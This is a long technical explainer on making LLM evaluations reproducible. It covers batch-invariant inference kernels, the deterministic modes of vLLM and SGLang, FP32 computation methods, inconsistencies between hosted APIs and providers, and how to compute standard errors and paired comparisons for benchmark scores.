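Normalization divides each token's vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. The version from Thinking Machines computes each token's sum on a single core. Each core handles several tokens in turn when there are more tokens than cores, and some cores stay idle when there are fewer, since the sums are not split.

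A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, gives only 64 tiles, too few to fill a large GPU. An ordinary library would then split the sums among more cores, and for very small batches it might also switch to a different tensor-core instruction. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every shape. Thinking Machines' version ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that peak speed fell by 63%.

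Attention is harder to make repeatable because it sums over all the earlier tokens, and the order of addition must not depend on how many of those tokens were already in the KV cache. Thinking Machines therefore writes the new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts, so the kernel always processes one continuous sequence.

During decode, each request has only one new token, so an ordinary kernel keeps the GPU busy by splitting the earlier tokens into equal pieces. It might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, it always cuts 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

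When the scheduler divides a long prompt, it must cut it only between these pieces. In an example from LMSYS, SGLang processes up to 8,192 prompt tokens per step, with pieces of 2,048, and receives two prompts of 6,000 tokens each. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens in the step. The ordinary scheduler would fill that space from the second prompt, cutting that prompt's second piece after 144 tokens. The deterministic scheduler stops at the end of the second prompt's first piece, after 2,048 tokens.

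### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer batch-invariant kernels as a launch option. The table follows vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* as of late 2026.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Option | `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` | `--enable-deterministic-inference` |
| Hardware | NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward, AMD Instinct, Intel GPUs | NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, Huawei Ascend |
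| Models | More than 40 tested, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, Qwen3, Llama 3 and gpt-oss | Examples for Qwen3 8B, Llama and Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Known gap | Multi-GPU runs of models with certain unusual layer sizes | No prefix caching with the FlashInfer attention backend |

vLLM still labels its mode as beta. Its tested list includes two small vision-language models, Qwen3-VL 2B and 4B, but only with a single image or video as input.

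*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s. The log probabilities of the first 16 output tokens stayed bit-for-bit the same when the researchers changed the other requests in the batch, the request's position and the share of its prompt that came from the cache. They also ran GSM8K in SGLang at three levels of load. In the standard mode, Qwen's text changed on 790 of the 1,319 problems and its final answer on 33, although its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In the deterministic mode no text changed, and accuracy was 93.6%.

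SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 when a request doesn't specify one, so five repeated runs at temperature 0.7 would return the same answers and wrongly suggest that the score has no variance. Xin and colleagues also found that seeded answers stayed the same when every request in the batch sampled with temperature, but changed in all 20 tests in which another request used greedy decoding or top-p. Evaluators should therefore not mix sampling settings on one server.

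The measured slowdowns vary widely.

| Measured by | Setup | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Modified vLLM, Qwen3 8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 1.6× total time (42 seconds against 26) |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3 8B, one H200, 256 requests | 1.24× to 1.55× total time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 requests | 24% to 36% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two larger models, four H100s | 1.59× to 6.34× latency per output token |
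| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, the same models and GPUs | 2.83× to 10.3× latency per output token |

Thinking Machines' time was 55 seconds before it improved the attention kernel. The largest factors in the last two rows come from servers that received requests faster than the deterministic mode could process them, so the queue kept growing. Total time or throughput is more relevant to an evaluator who submits a fixed set of questions and waits. These measures suggest allowing 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual time for a small model on one GPU, though doubling it is safer for larger models on several GPUs.

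Much of this slowdown may be avoidable. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only because the engine uses its size to choose among kernels. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that determine this choice and keeps the fast kernels. Its latency was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard engine's. However, Detent needs tuning for each workload, and with values tuned for one type of traffic, it took up to 4.17 times as long on another. Different values can also produce different text, so repeating a result requires using the same values.

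FP8 models can break batch invariance even if the order of addition is fixed. Some engines scale the numbers in a layer by a factor computed from the whole batch, so the content of other requests can affect the result. Xin and colleagues recommend scaling each token separately or using a fixed factor.

### Checking fast output against a replay

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request on a server, including those that do not need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests in SGLang and added an eleventh. Total throughput was 931 tokens per second when the eleventh was ordinary, but 415 when it needed the deterministic mode. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 tokens per second when the eleventh request needed repeatable output.

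LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then runs the model again over a fixed number of those tokens at once. This replay always has the same shape, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If the engine has generated three new tokens and the replay matches the first but not the second, LLM-42 keeps the first, takes the second from the replay, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the KV cache entries with those from the replay, because small errors in the original entries could affect later tokens.

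Short replays use the GPU poorly, but long ones waste more work after a mismatch. In Gond and colleagues' test of replay lengths, more than half the requests had no mismatch, but the share of recomputed tokens rose from 6.8% with replays of 32 tokens to 46.4% with 256. They therefore replay short stretches of several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight.

LLM-42 has the most overhead when every request must be repeatable, as an evaluation usually requires. Even then, it had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, but SGLang's mode has since become much faster. Xin and colleagues ran their own version of LLM-42 in a newer version of SGLang. When every request was deterministic, its latencies were 3.9 to 5.1 times those of Detent, the competing system they were promoting. In most of their checks, however, their version of LLM-42 performed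 almost the same as the original. LLM-42 makes most sense for a few test requests on a server that mainly does other work. It cannot yet share cached prompts between requests, which adds overhead to benchmarks with long common instructions.

### FP32 arithmetic with 16-bit storage

An evaluator who needs the same answers on different GPUs can run the model in FP32. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles both memory use and time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

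With LayerCast, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in all six configurations tested, which combined two or four A100s with three batch sizes. With BF16, its scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. On MATH500, its scores varied by 0.2 points with LayerCast and 3.2 points with BF16.

Very long answers can diverge even in full FP32. Across the 12 configurations in the main experiment by Yuan and colleagues, this happened to 24% of one reasoning model's answers to hard LiveCodeBench problems and 30% of the other's.

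Software can also run a nominally FP32 calculation in TF32, a tensor-core format that keeps only 10 fraction bits. Cooper and colleagues found that TF32's errors were about as large as BF16's. PyTorch's option to turn TF32 off had no effect on kernels written in Triton, a common language for GPU code. Those kernels need TF32 turned off at each multiplication.

### Identical sums on different GPUs

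LayerCast uses NVIDIA's library for multiplication, so the order of addition varies by GPU. It also writes out a full FP32 copy of each matrix and reads it back, so it saves storage but not memory traffic. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, halves the traffic by converting the weights inside the multiplication kernel, and it uses four rules to fix the order of addition. Cooper and colleagues also tested what happens without each rule.

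| Rule | Result without the rule | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use standard FP32 instructions, never tensor cores | None of 9 multiplications matched across A100, L40S and H100 | Kernels take 2.4× as long as TF32 in decode and 5.6× in prefill |
| Never tune kernels on the local GPU | 7 of 9 matched | 1.4% more time at the median |
| Split a sum by its length alone and add the subtotals in a fixed order | 1 of 6 matched | None |
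| Use the same settings for batch sizes 1 to 64 | 4 of 18 cases gave the same result at every batch size | 5% to 25% at batch sizes up to 16 on the A100 and H100 |

With all four rules in place, every case matched. The second rule matters because automatic tuning picks whichever kernel runs fastest in a trial. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only 3 of the 9 multiplications, and repeated searches on one GPU gave different settings. The fourth rule covers batch sizes only up to 64, so an evaluator can't use larger batches.

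In complete benchmark runs, ReproFuse was 1.17 to 1.43 times faster than LayerCast on the A100 and H100. On the L40S, which has slower memory but fast FP32 units, it was 1.6 to 3.1 times faster. These figures compare two FP32 methods, and neither uses the tensor cores that make ordinary BF16 fast.

Only one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark still showed a difference between GPUs. On one GSM8K problem, Qwen3 4B gave two tokens exactly equal scores on the H100, while on the other two GPUs one token led by 0.0000038 nats. Cooper and colleagues traced this to the first layer's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace and which gave slightly different results on the H100. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs. ReproFuse therefore guarantees identical computation in the linear layers, but identical text is very likely rather than guaranteed. Cooper and colleagues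 tested it on single NVIDIA GPUs, and it is not known whether the results would match on another manufacturer's chips.

### Does repeatability hide variation?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic inference as a general goal. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over answers, so an evaluation based on one answer per question misses both abilities and rare dangerous outputs. They consider a stable distribution of answers and stable meaning more important than bit-identical output.

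Their experiments, however, compare greedy decoding with sampling. In one of them, 17 models answered four kinds of language-understanding questions in original and reworded forms, once with greedy decoding and ten times at temperature 0.7 with a majority vote. With greedy decoding, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals. With the vote, it was 85% to 91%. That gap is hard to interpret because, if the answer is a single token, greedy decoding already returns the most probable label, which the vote estimates.

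Batch-invariant kernels also work with sampling, so none of this counts against them. An evaluator can draw 100 answers with 100 seeds, study how they vary, and reproduce any of them. This helps most with rare failures, because a developer can replay the exact run that produced a dangerous answer. Joshi and colleagues themselves call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing. Part of their objection still holds, because a fixed set of seeds is only a sample, and developers who always test with the same seeds could end up tuning a model to them.

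Bitwise repeatability lets others check a result but does not make it correct. Ollama's faulty defaults produced the same low GSM8K score in all twelve runs. The DeepSeek model's FP32 greedy score on AIME'24 was 43.3% in every configuration, but Yuan and colleagues found that its sampled answers at temperature 0.7 averaged about 54%. A user who samples would therefore get a score about 11 points higher, on average, than the greedy one.

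### When each step is worth its cost

Debugging is the clearest case for an engine's deterministic mode. A developer who changes one line of code and reruns 300 questions needs to know that any new answer comes from the change. A run of that size is practical even if it takes twice as long as usual. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

An audit needs a result that someone else can reproduce later. If the auditor can use the same GPU type, GPU count and engine version, the deterministic mode is enough, provided the evaluator has saved the exact software and settings. If the auditor has a different NVIDIA GPU, ReproFuse comes closest to a guarantee, and LayerCast is the fallback for models that need several GPUs. The original run must use the same method as the audit, because neither ReproFuse nor LayerCast can reproduce an ordinary BF16 run.

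A leaderboard that runs every model on its own machines can use the deterministic mode to settle disputes about individual answers. If teams submit scores from their own hardware, averages over several sampled runs are more useful than bitwise-identical outputs. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging when there is enough compute, and FP32 when a score has to come from a single greedy run.

Research comparisons often benefit more from extra runs than from deterministic inference. If the deterministic mode takes 1.35 times as long, the compute for 20 ordinary runs is enough for about 15 deterministic ones, and the error from random draws grows by about 15%. The exception is a study that counts how many answers change after a small edit to the prompt or the model, because numerical noise does not average out of that count.

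## Evaluating a model through someone else's API

Many evaluators send requests to a hosted API instead of running the model themselves. This is the only way to reach closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, and for large open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) it is often easier than finding the GPUs. The host, rather than the evaluator, then picks the hardware, number format, engine version and prompt template, and its traffic determines how requests are batched. The evaluator usually sees none of this and cannot turn on a deterministic mode.

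*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists changes a provider can make while keeping the model's name. The provider may quantize the weights (store them with fewer bits), fine-tune them, add a watermark or a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the default decoding settings, or send some requests to a related model.

Routing adds more uncertainty. A router such as OpenRouter offers many models through one API and forwards each request to one of several hosts. Cloud platforms can also move requests between regions. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Northern Virginia is the only region where Amazon's Bedrock service can keep a request for that model in-region. Elsewhere, Bedrock may send the request to another region, in some cases anywhere in the world.

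### Which models still accept sampling settings

Developers have removed temperature, top-p and top-k from many of their newest models. The table gives the rules in their documentation and in Amazon's.

| Model | Temperature, top-p and top-k |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Any value other than the default returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Each of the three can return an error |
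| Claude Fable 5, on Bedrock | Temperature 1 or unset; top-p at least 0.99 and below 1, or unset; no top-k |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on Bedrock | Temperature 1 or unset; top-p 0.99 or unset; never both together; no top-k |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit all three; some values return an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Omit temperature and top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Omit temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is "none" |

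The Opus rule comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), the Haiku rule from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and the Fable 5.2 rule from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the values for that model. The last two rows follow OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Users can set a temperature only when reasoning is off, and reasoning cannot be turned off in Astra or 6.1 Sol. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 already had the same condition for temperature, and a request with top-p failed whenever reasoning was on.

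An evaluator therefore cannot use greedy decoding on these models or tune the temperature for pass@k. Every answer is a random draw at the developer's chosen settings. OpenAI also does not return log probabilities under the same condition, so the evaluator cannot record the probability of the correct token or measure decision margins.

Sending every setting at its neutral value, the usual precaution, can fail here too. Bedrock rejects a top-p of 1 for Fable 5 because it lies just outside the accepted range. For Fable 5.1, two values that are each permitted cause an error when sent together. The evaluator should omit these settings and record that the developer's defaults applied.

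The only setting still adjustable is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so a script that switches between them without setting effort also changes the effort. Anthropic warns that the request still succeeds, and that the change shows up only in cost, latency and results. On Fable 5.2, thinking also counts toward the output limit, so a small limit can leave no room for visible text.

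### When a logged temperature never applied

An evaluator who gets an error knows that a setting is invalid, but a router can hide the problem. OpenRouter silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, and the request succeeds. OpenRouter documents the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5. Some client libraries also strip unsupported settings before sending a request. In either case, the evaluator's log can record "temperature 0" for a model that sampled at its default temperature.

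Suppose a team runs Opus 4.7 once through OpenRouter on 200 questions. It sets the temperature to 0 and assumes that the score contains no sampling noise, but the setting is not applied. If the variance from random draws averages 0.1 per question, those draws alone give the score a standard error of 2.2 points, so a 3-point lead over another model could easily be luck. A team that tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 would be running the model at the same temperature all three times. It would find no consistent effect and might wrongly report that the model is insensitive to temperature.

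Similarly, until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its `reasoning.effort` setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although its `verbosity` setting did control effort. Any earlier comparison of effort levels that relied on `reasoning.effort` for these models therefore tested the same configuration each time. OpenRouter accepts token limits on reasoning for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, but they still have no effect.

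One way to check whether a temperature setting took effect is to send the same request directly to the developer's API, which should return an error if the setting is unsupported. Another is to send an open-ended prompt ten times at temperature 0. Numerical noise usually takes a while to change a greedy answer, so if the answers differ in their first few words, the setting probably wasn't applied. This second check works only with reasoning off, because a hidden chain of thought may diverge long before the visible answer begins.

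### Seeds and fingerprints

In 2023, OpenAI added a seed setting to its chat API but promised only a best effort at repeatable output. It also added a `system_fingerprint` to each response, which identifies the server configuration. If the fingerprint changes, the same seed may give a different answer.

An unchanged fingerprint does not guarantee the same answer, even with a fixed seed. The fingerprint does not show which requests were batched together, and a different batch can change the answer.

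OpenAI does not list the seed among the parameters to remove for GPT-6, but the seed may still have no effect. An evaluator can test this by requesting ten answers to the same prompt with one seed and ten with different seeds. If the first ten agree no more closely than the second ten, the seed is not making the answers more repeatable. The same test works for hosts of open-weight models, since an API can accept a seed and ignore it.

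### Repeated runs at settings meant to be deterministic

In an early study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, at settings that should have made the output deterministic. They ran each model ten times on each of eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

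They also compared a best possible score, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, with a worst possible score, which requires all ten to be right. The gap, which reached 70 points, is the share of questions that the model answered correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. Adding runs can only widen it, so it describes how unstable individual answers were and greatly exaggerates the uncertainty of an average score. The models are now old, and several newer ones no longer allow the study's settings.

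Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, separate the host's effect from the model's. They classified each of a set of sentences from British party manifestos by ideology 100 times. They used eight open-weight models through OpenRouter, which spread the requests over 33 hosts, and ran five model configurations on their own hardware. The experiment produced about a million labels.

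Models accessed through OpenRouter gave between 26% and 92% of sentences the same label all 100 times, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature 0, every label was reproducible. The instability therefore came from the hosted service, not from the task or the advice to use temperature 0.

However, unanimity over 100 draws is a strict test. If every sentence had a 1.3% chance of departing from its usual label on each draw, only about 27% of sentences would be unanimous. The lowest figure could therefore come from labels that are consistent nearly 99% of the time. It could also come from a worse pattern, in which a minority of sentences switch labels constantly. The first pattern would hardly matter to a researcher estimating a party's average position, but either pattern would matter to one who publishes the label of each sentence.

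The study also found that, for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts rather than between them. Using a single host therefore removes the differences between companies, but not the effects of batching, mixed hardware or anything else that varies within that company's service.

### One open-weight model at many hosts

Differences between hosts can be much larger than rerun noise. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times per host, with high reasoning effort. Willison (2025) reported the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* and added updated scores five days later.

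| Host | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, and a small change in the underlying scores can move a median by a whole problem. Parasail's deficit and Amazon's decline are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Azure's original deficit was four problems over 32 runs, which is far too large for random sampling to explain.

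A Microsoft engineer confirmed that Azure's servers ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request used medium effort instead of high. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to match the leaders. CompactifAI's much lower score is probably due to the heavy compression of the models it serves, although the company's publicity said they retained the original accuracy.

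Hosts also differ in how they handle tool calls. OpenAI added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss code repository so that hosts can check their own handling. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI went further in 2025 with its K2 Vendor Verifier, which checks companies that host its open-weight model Kimi K2. The verifier sends each vendor the same set of requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It checks whether the vendor's version calls a tool in the same cases and whether each call's arguments match the required format. In the first results, some vendors returned malformed calls that Moonshot's own API did not.

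That design uses the developer's service as the standard, which makes sense for detecting a faulty conversion. It cannot rule out faults in the developer's own service, and sampling prevents perfect agreement even between two correct deployments.

Failed requests are another source of false differences. Li and colleagues examined hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that some failures returned HTTP status 200, the code for success, with either an empty body or an error message in the body. A harness that checks only the status code would score both as wrong answers. Context windows also varied between hosts, so a prompt that fits on one host may be too long for another.

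The study doesn't report how often these failures happen, so it shows that they occur but not how much they would change a score. It also didn't compare answer quality. Several of its researchers belong to the team behind AI Ping, the routing service that supplied the data, a conflict of interest the study acknowledges.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Even a developer's own API can change during an evaluation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

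The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Repeating a benchmark that day would not have averaged out the fault's effect, because one evaluator could get many affected answers and another none.

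The second was a configuration error on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third affected top-k selection. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return the wrong ones. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, dropping Canberra from the list would leave Sydney as the most likely answer, even though the model gave Canberra a higher probability. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

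To anyone outside Anthropic, the third fault would have looked like ordinary nondeterminism. Anthropic's own evaluations did not clearly show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An external evaluator with a few hundred questions would have been less likely to notice it.

Providers can also deliberately change a model after its release. According to Anthropic, text from Claude Opus 4.7, which launched in April, has carried a watermark since November 2026. Raschka explains that such a watermark combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to score each candidate token, then biases sampling toward candidates with favorable scores. Over many tokens, this leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find.

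Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the watermark does not affect the meaning or quality of the text, so a benchmark average should not change much. The watermark matters more to someone comparing word choice before and after its introduction. The rollout on Bedrock was due to finish by November 10, about a week after the announcement, so for a few days whether a text had a watermark could depend on the platform. On Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts sampling settings, text generated at a non-default temperature may not have the watermark.

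A fallback can even change which model answers. Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that decline some requests, and the optional `fallbacks` setting retries them on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. This is useful in a product, but in a benchmark it produces a score that mixes two models. With the setting off, the evaluator has to count refusals separately, because they can look like successful responses. AWS notes that Fable 5 returns refusals with status 200 and a stop reason of "refusal", and that it refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models.

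Providers eventually retire the models they serve through an API. Anthropic, for example, announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API two months later. After a model is retired, saved responses may be the only evidence that anyone can recheck.

### A procedure for hosted models

These steps make it easier to tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the service, but they cannot make a hosted model repeatable.

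1. **Fix the route.** For a closed model, use the developer's own API unless the aim is to test another platform. For an open-weight model, name one host and forbid the router to switch to another. OpenRouter does this through the `order` and `allow_fallbacks` fields of its `provider` setting. Turn off fallbacks to other models as well.

2. **Fix the version as far as the API allows.** Some names include a date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Newer ones often do not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the default snapshot as plain `gpt-6-astra`, so the evaluator has to supply the date by recording when each request ran. Set the reasoning effort explicitly, and confirm that the API applies it by checking that the number of output tokens differs between low and high effort.

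3. **Save the whole exchange.** Keep each request as sent, the raw response, the time, the host's name, the model name it returned, the response ID, any fingerprint, the token counts and the stop reason. Higton and colleagues also recommend reporting the fullest available metadata and the raw responses. Without the host's name, nobody can later separate a difference between hosts from a difference between models.

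4. **Run a fixed set of test prompts before and after the benchmark.** Include questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, since a slight decline will not show on questions it always gets right. Add a tool call, a long document with a fact to retrieve, and a problem that requires repeating numbers, because each can reveal a different serving fault. Compare token counts as well as accuracy. A host that ignores high effort, as Azure did, would probably show up there first.

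5. **Repeat part of the benchmark on another day.** When comparing two models or two prompts, alternate between them throughout the run. If all the requests for one prompt go out on Monday and all those for the other on Tuesday, a change at the host looks like an effect of the prompt. A larger sample does not help, because both averages become more precise while the gap between the two days remains.

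6. **Attach the date to the result.** "Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API at high effort, December 2–4, 2026" describes what the evaluator tested. "Claude Fable 5.2" alone implies that the score will hold for any host and at any time.

Matching results on the step 4 test prompts before and after a benchmark rule out a large, constant fault but not a small or intermittent one. With 20 prompts, ten answers per prompt and an average score of 70%, the standard error from random sampling is at most 3.2 points per round and 4.6 points for the difference between rounds, so only a drop of about 9 points would clearly stand out. A fault as large as Azure's would probably be visible. Anthropic's routing fault, at its initial rate of 0.8%, would have affected one or two of the 200 answers. Even at 16%, if it had halved the accuracy of the affected answers, the average would have fallen by less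 than 6 points.

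## Repeating runs and putting error bars on scores

Suppose a model scores 50% on a 30-question test. The standard error of that score is its typical distance from the true value, which can mean either the model's average over endless reruns of the same 30 questions or its average over all the questions the test might have contained. After 16 runs, the error for new questions can be five times the error for the same questions, and further runs barely reduce the larger error.

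### Same questions or new questions

For $n$ questions with $K$ runs each, the variance of the mean score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{B + W/K}{n}$$

This is Miller's variance per question divided by $n$. Here $B$ is the variance between questions and $W$ is the average variance within a question, where a question with success rate $x$ has variance $x(1-x)$. The standard error is the square root of this expression. For a claim about only these $n$ questions, the $B$ term is omitted.

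Suppose half the questions in the 30-question test have a success rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.1. Every rate is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so $B$ is 0.4², or 0.16, and $W$ is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

| Runs per question | Standard error, new questions | Standard error, the same 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 4 | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 7.3 | 0.7 |

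An evaluator can use the right-hand column to tell whether someone else who runs this test would get a similar score, or whether an update changed the model's performance on it. The middle column applies to any claim about ability, such as how the model would do on next year's exam. More runs can't bring the figures in that column below 7.3 points, because the test still has only 30 questions.

A common mistake is to pool all the answers and treat them as independent. For sixteen runs of 30 questions, this means 480 answers and a standard error of 2.3 points, which is wrong for both purposes. As Didenko and colleagues explain, several answers to one question are not independent. The 2.3 points would be correct for 480 different questions of the same kind, asked once each. An evaluator who can collect 480 answers and has a large supply of questions should therefore ask more questions instead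 of repeating the same ones.

Both errors are easy to estimate from saved results. The estimate for new questions is the standard deviation of the $n$ question averages, each taken over that question's $K$ scores, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The estimate for the same questions is the standard deviation of the $K$ run scores divided by $\sqrt{K}$.

The standard error needs a further correction when questions are related. If five questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all five. Didenko and colleagues give the usual inflation factor for the variance, $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the variance is 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent questions, and the standard error is about 1.5 times as large.

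*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, instead of individual wordings, when a question has several versions. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only 57% to 76% of the time. As a safeguard, the paper uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If such comparisons are significant much more often than 5% of the time, the error bars are too narrow.

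### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Subtracting one model's score from the other's, question by question, cancels that shared difficulty.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once. Both answer 120 correctly, A alone answers another 26 correctly, B alone answers another 10 correctly, and both miss 44. A scores 73% and B scores 65%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 4.6 points and a 95% interval from −1 to 17, so the result looks inconclusive.

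The paired calculation uses the 200 differences, which are +1 for 26 questions, −1 for 10 and 0 for the rest. Their standard deviation is 0.417, and dividing by $\sqrt{200}$ gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The interval now runs from about 2 to 14 points and excludes zero.

With $K$ runs per model, the variance of the gap is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \frac{D + (W_A + W_B)/K}{n}$$

where $D$ measures how much A's true lead varies from question to question. Because pairing removes shared difficulty, extra runs often help a comparison far more than they help a single score. Let model B have the success rates from the 30-question example, and let A's rate be 5 points higher on every question. $D$ is then zero. One run per model gives the gap a standard error of 7.7 points, and 16 runs give 1.9, enough to detect the 5-point lead, even though each model's own score for new questions is still uncertain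 by more than 7 points. Real leads vary between questions, and the more they vary, the less the extra runs achieve.

In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, a paired bootstrap redraws the questions at random many times and recalculates the score gap each time. With one answer per question, the gap was 1.7 times its standard error. Averaging each question's score over five consecutive training checkpoints raised this ratio to 3.5, but the averaged result describes all five checkpoints rather than the final one alone.

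Wang also points out that a leaderboard generally can't give each model one error bar that works for every comparison, because the noise in the gap between two scores depends on both models. Publishing the results for each question lets readers calculate the gap they care about.

### Reruns of claimed gains

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports new tests of small reasoning models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The tests used one harness, one type of GPU and ten seeds for each AIME test. The starting model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B, scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and 22.3% on AIME'25. The table shows how many points each further-trained model gained over it. The standard errors are calculated from the published spread over seeds, with each year's 30 problems treated as fixed.

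| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 ± 2.9 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 ± 2.1 | +2.4 ± 2.6 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 ± 2.4 | +1.7 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 2.6 | +8.0 ± 2.1 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and two other tests, but none of their three models gained more than one standard error here. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. FastCuRL may deserve more credit than they give it, since its gain is more than twice the standard error in both years, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result among the 14.

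They also suspect that some of the models are overfitted to AIME'24. STILL-3's results are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak because the drop in its gain from 6.0 to 1.7 points has a standard error of 3.5. None of these error bars accounts for the variation that new questions would add. Agreement between the two years is a better guide to performance on new questions than more seeds would be.

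Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks, because averages over fewer runs were still unstable. They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points, but independent runs of a 30-question test cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1, and no AIME'24 value in their tables exceeds 8.9. Five runs are still few, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can disagree. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 3.2 points.

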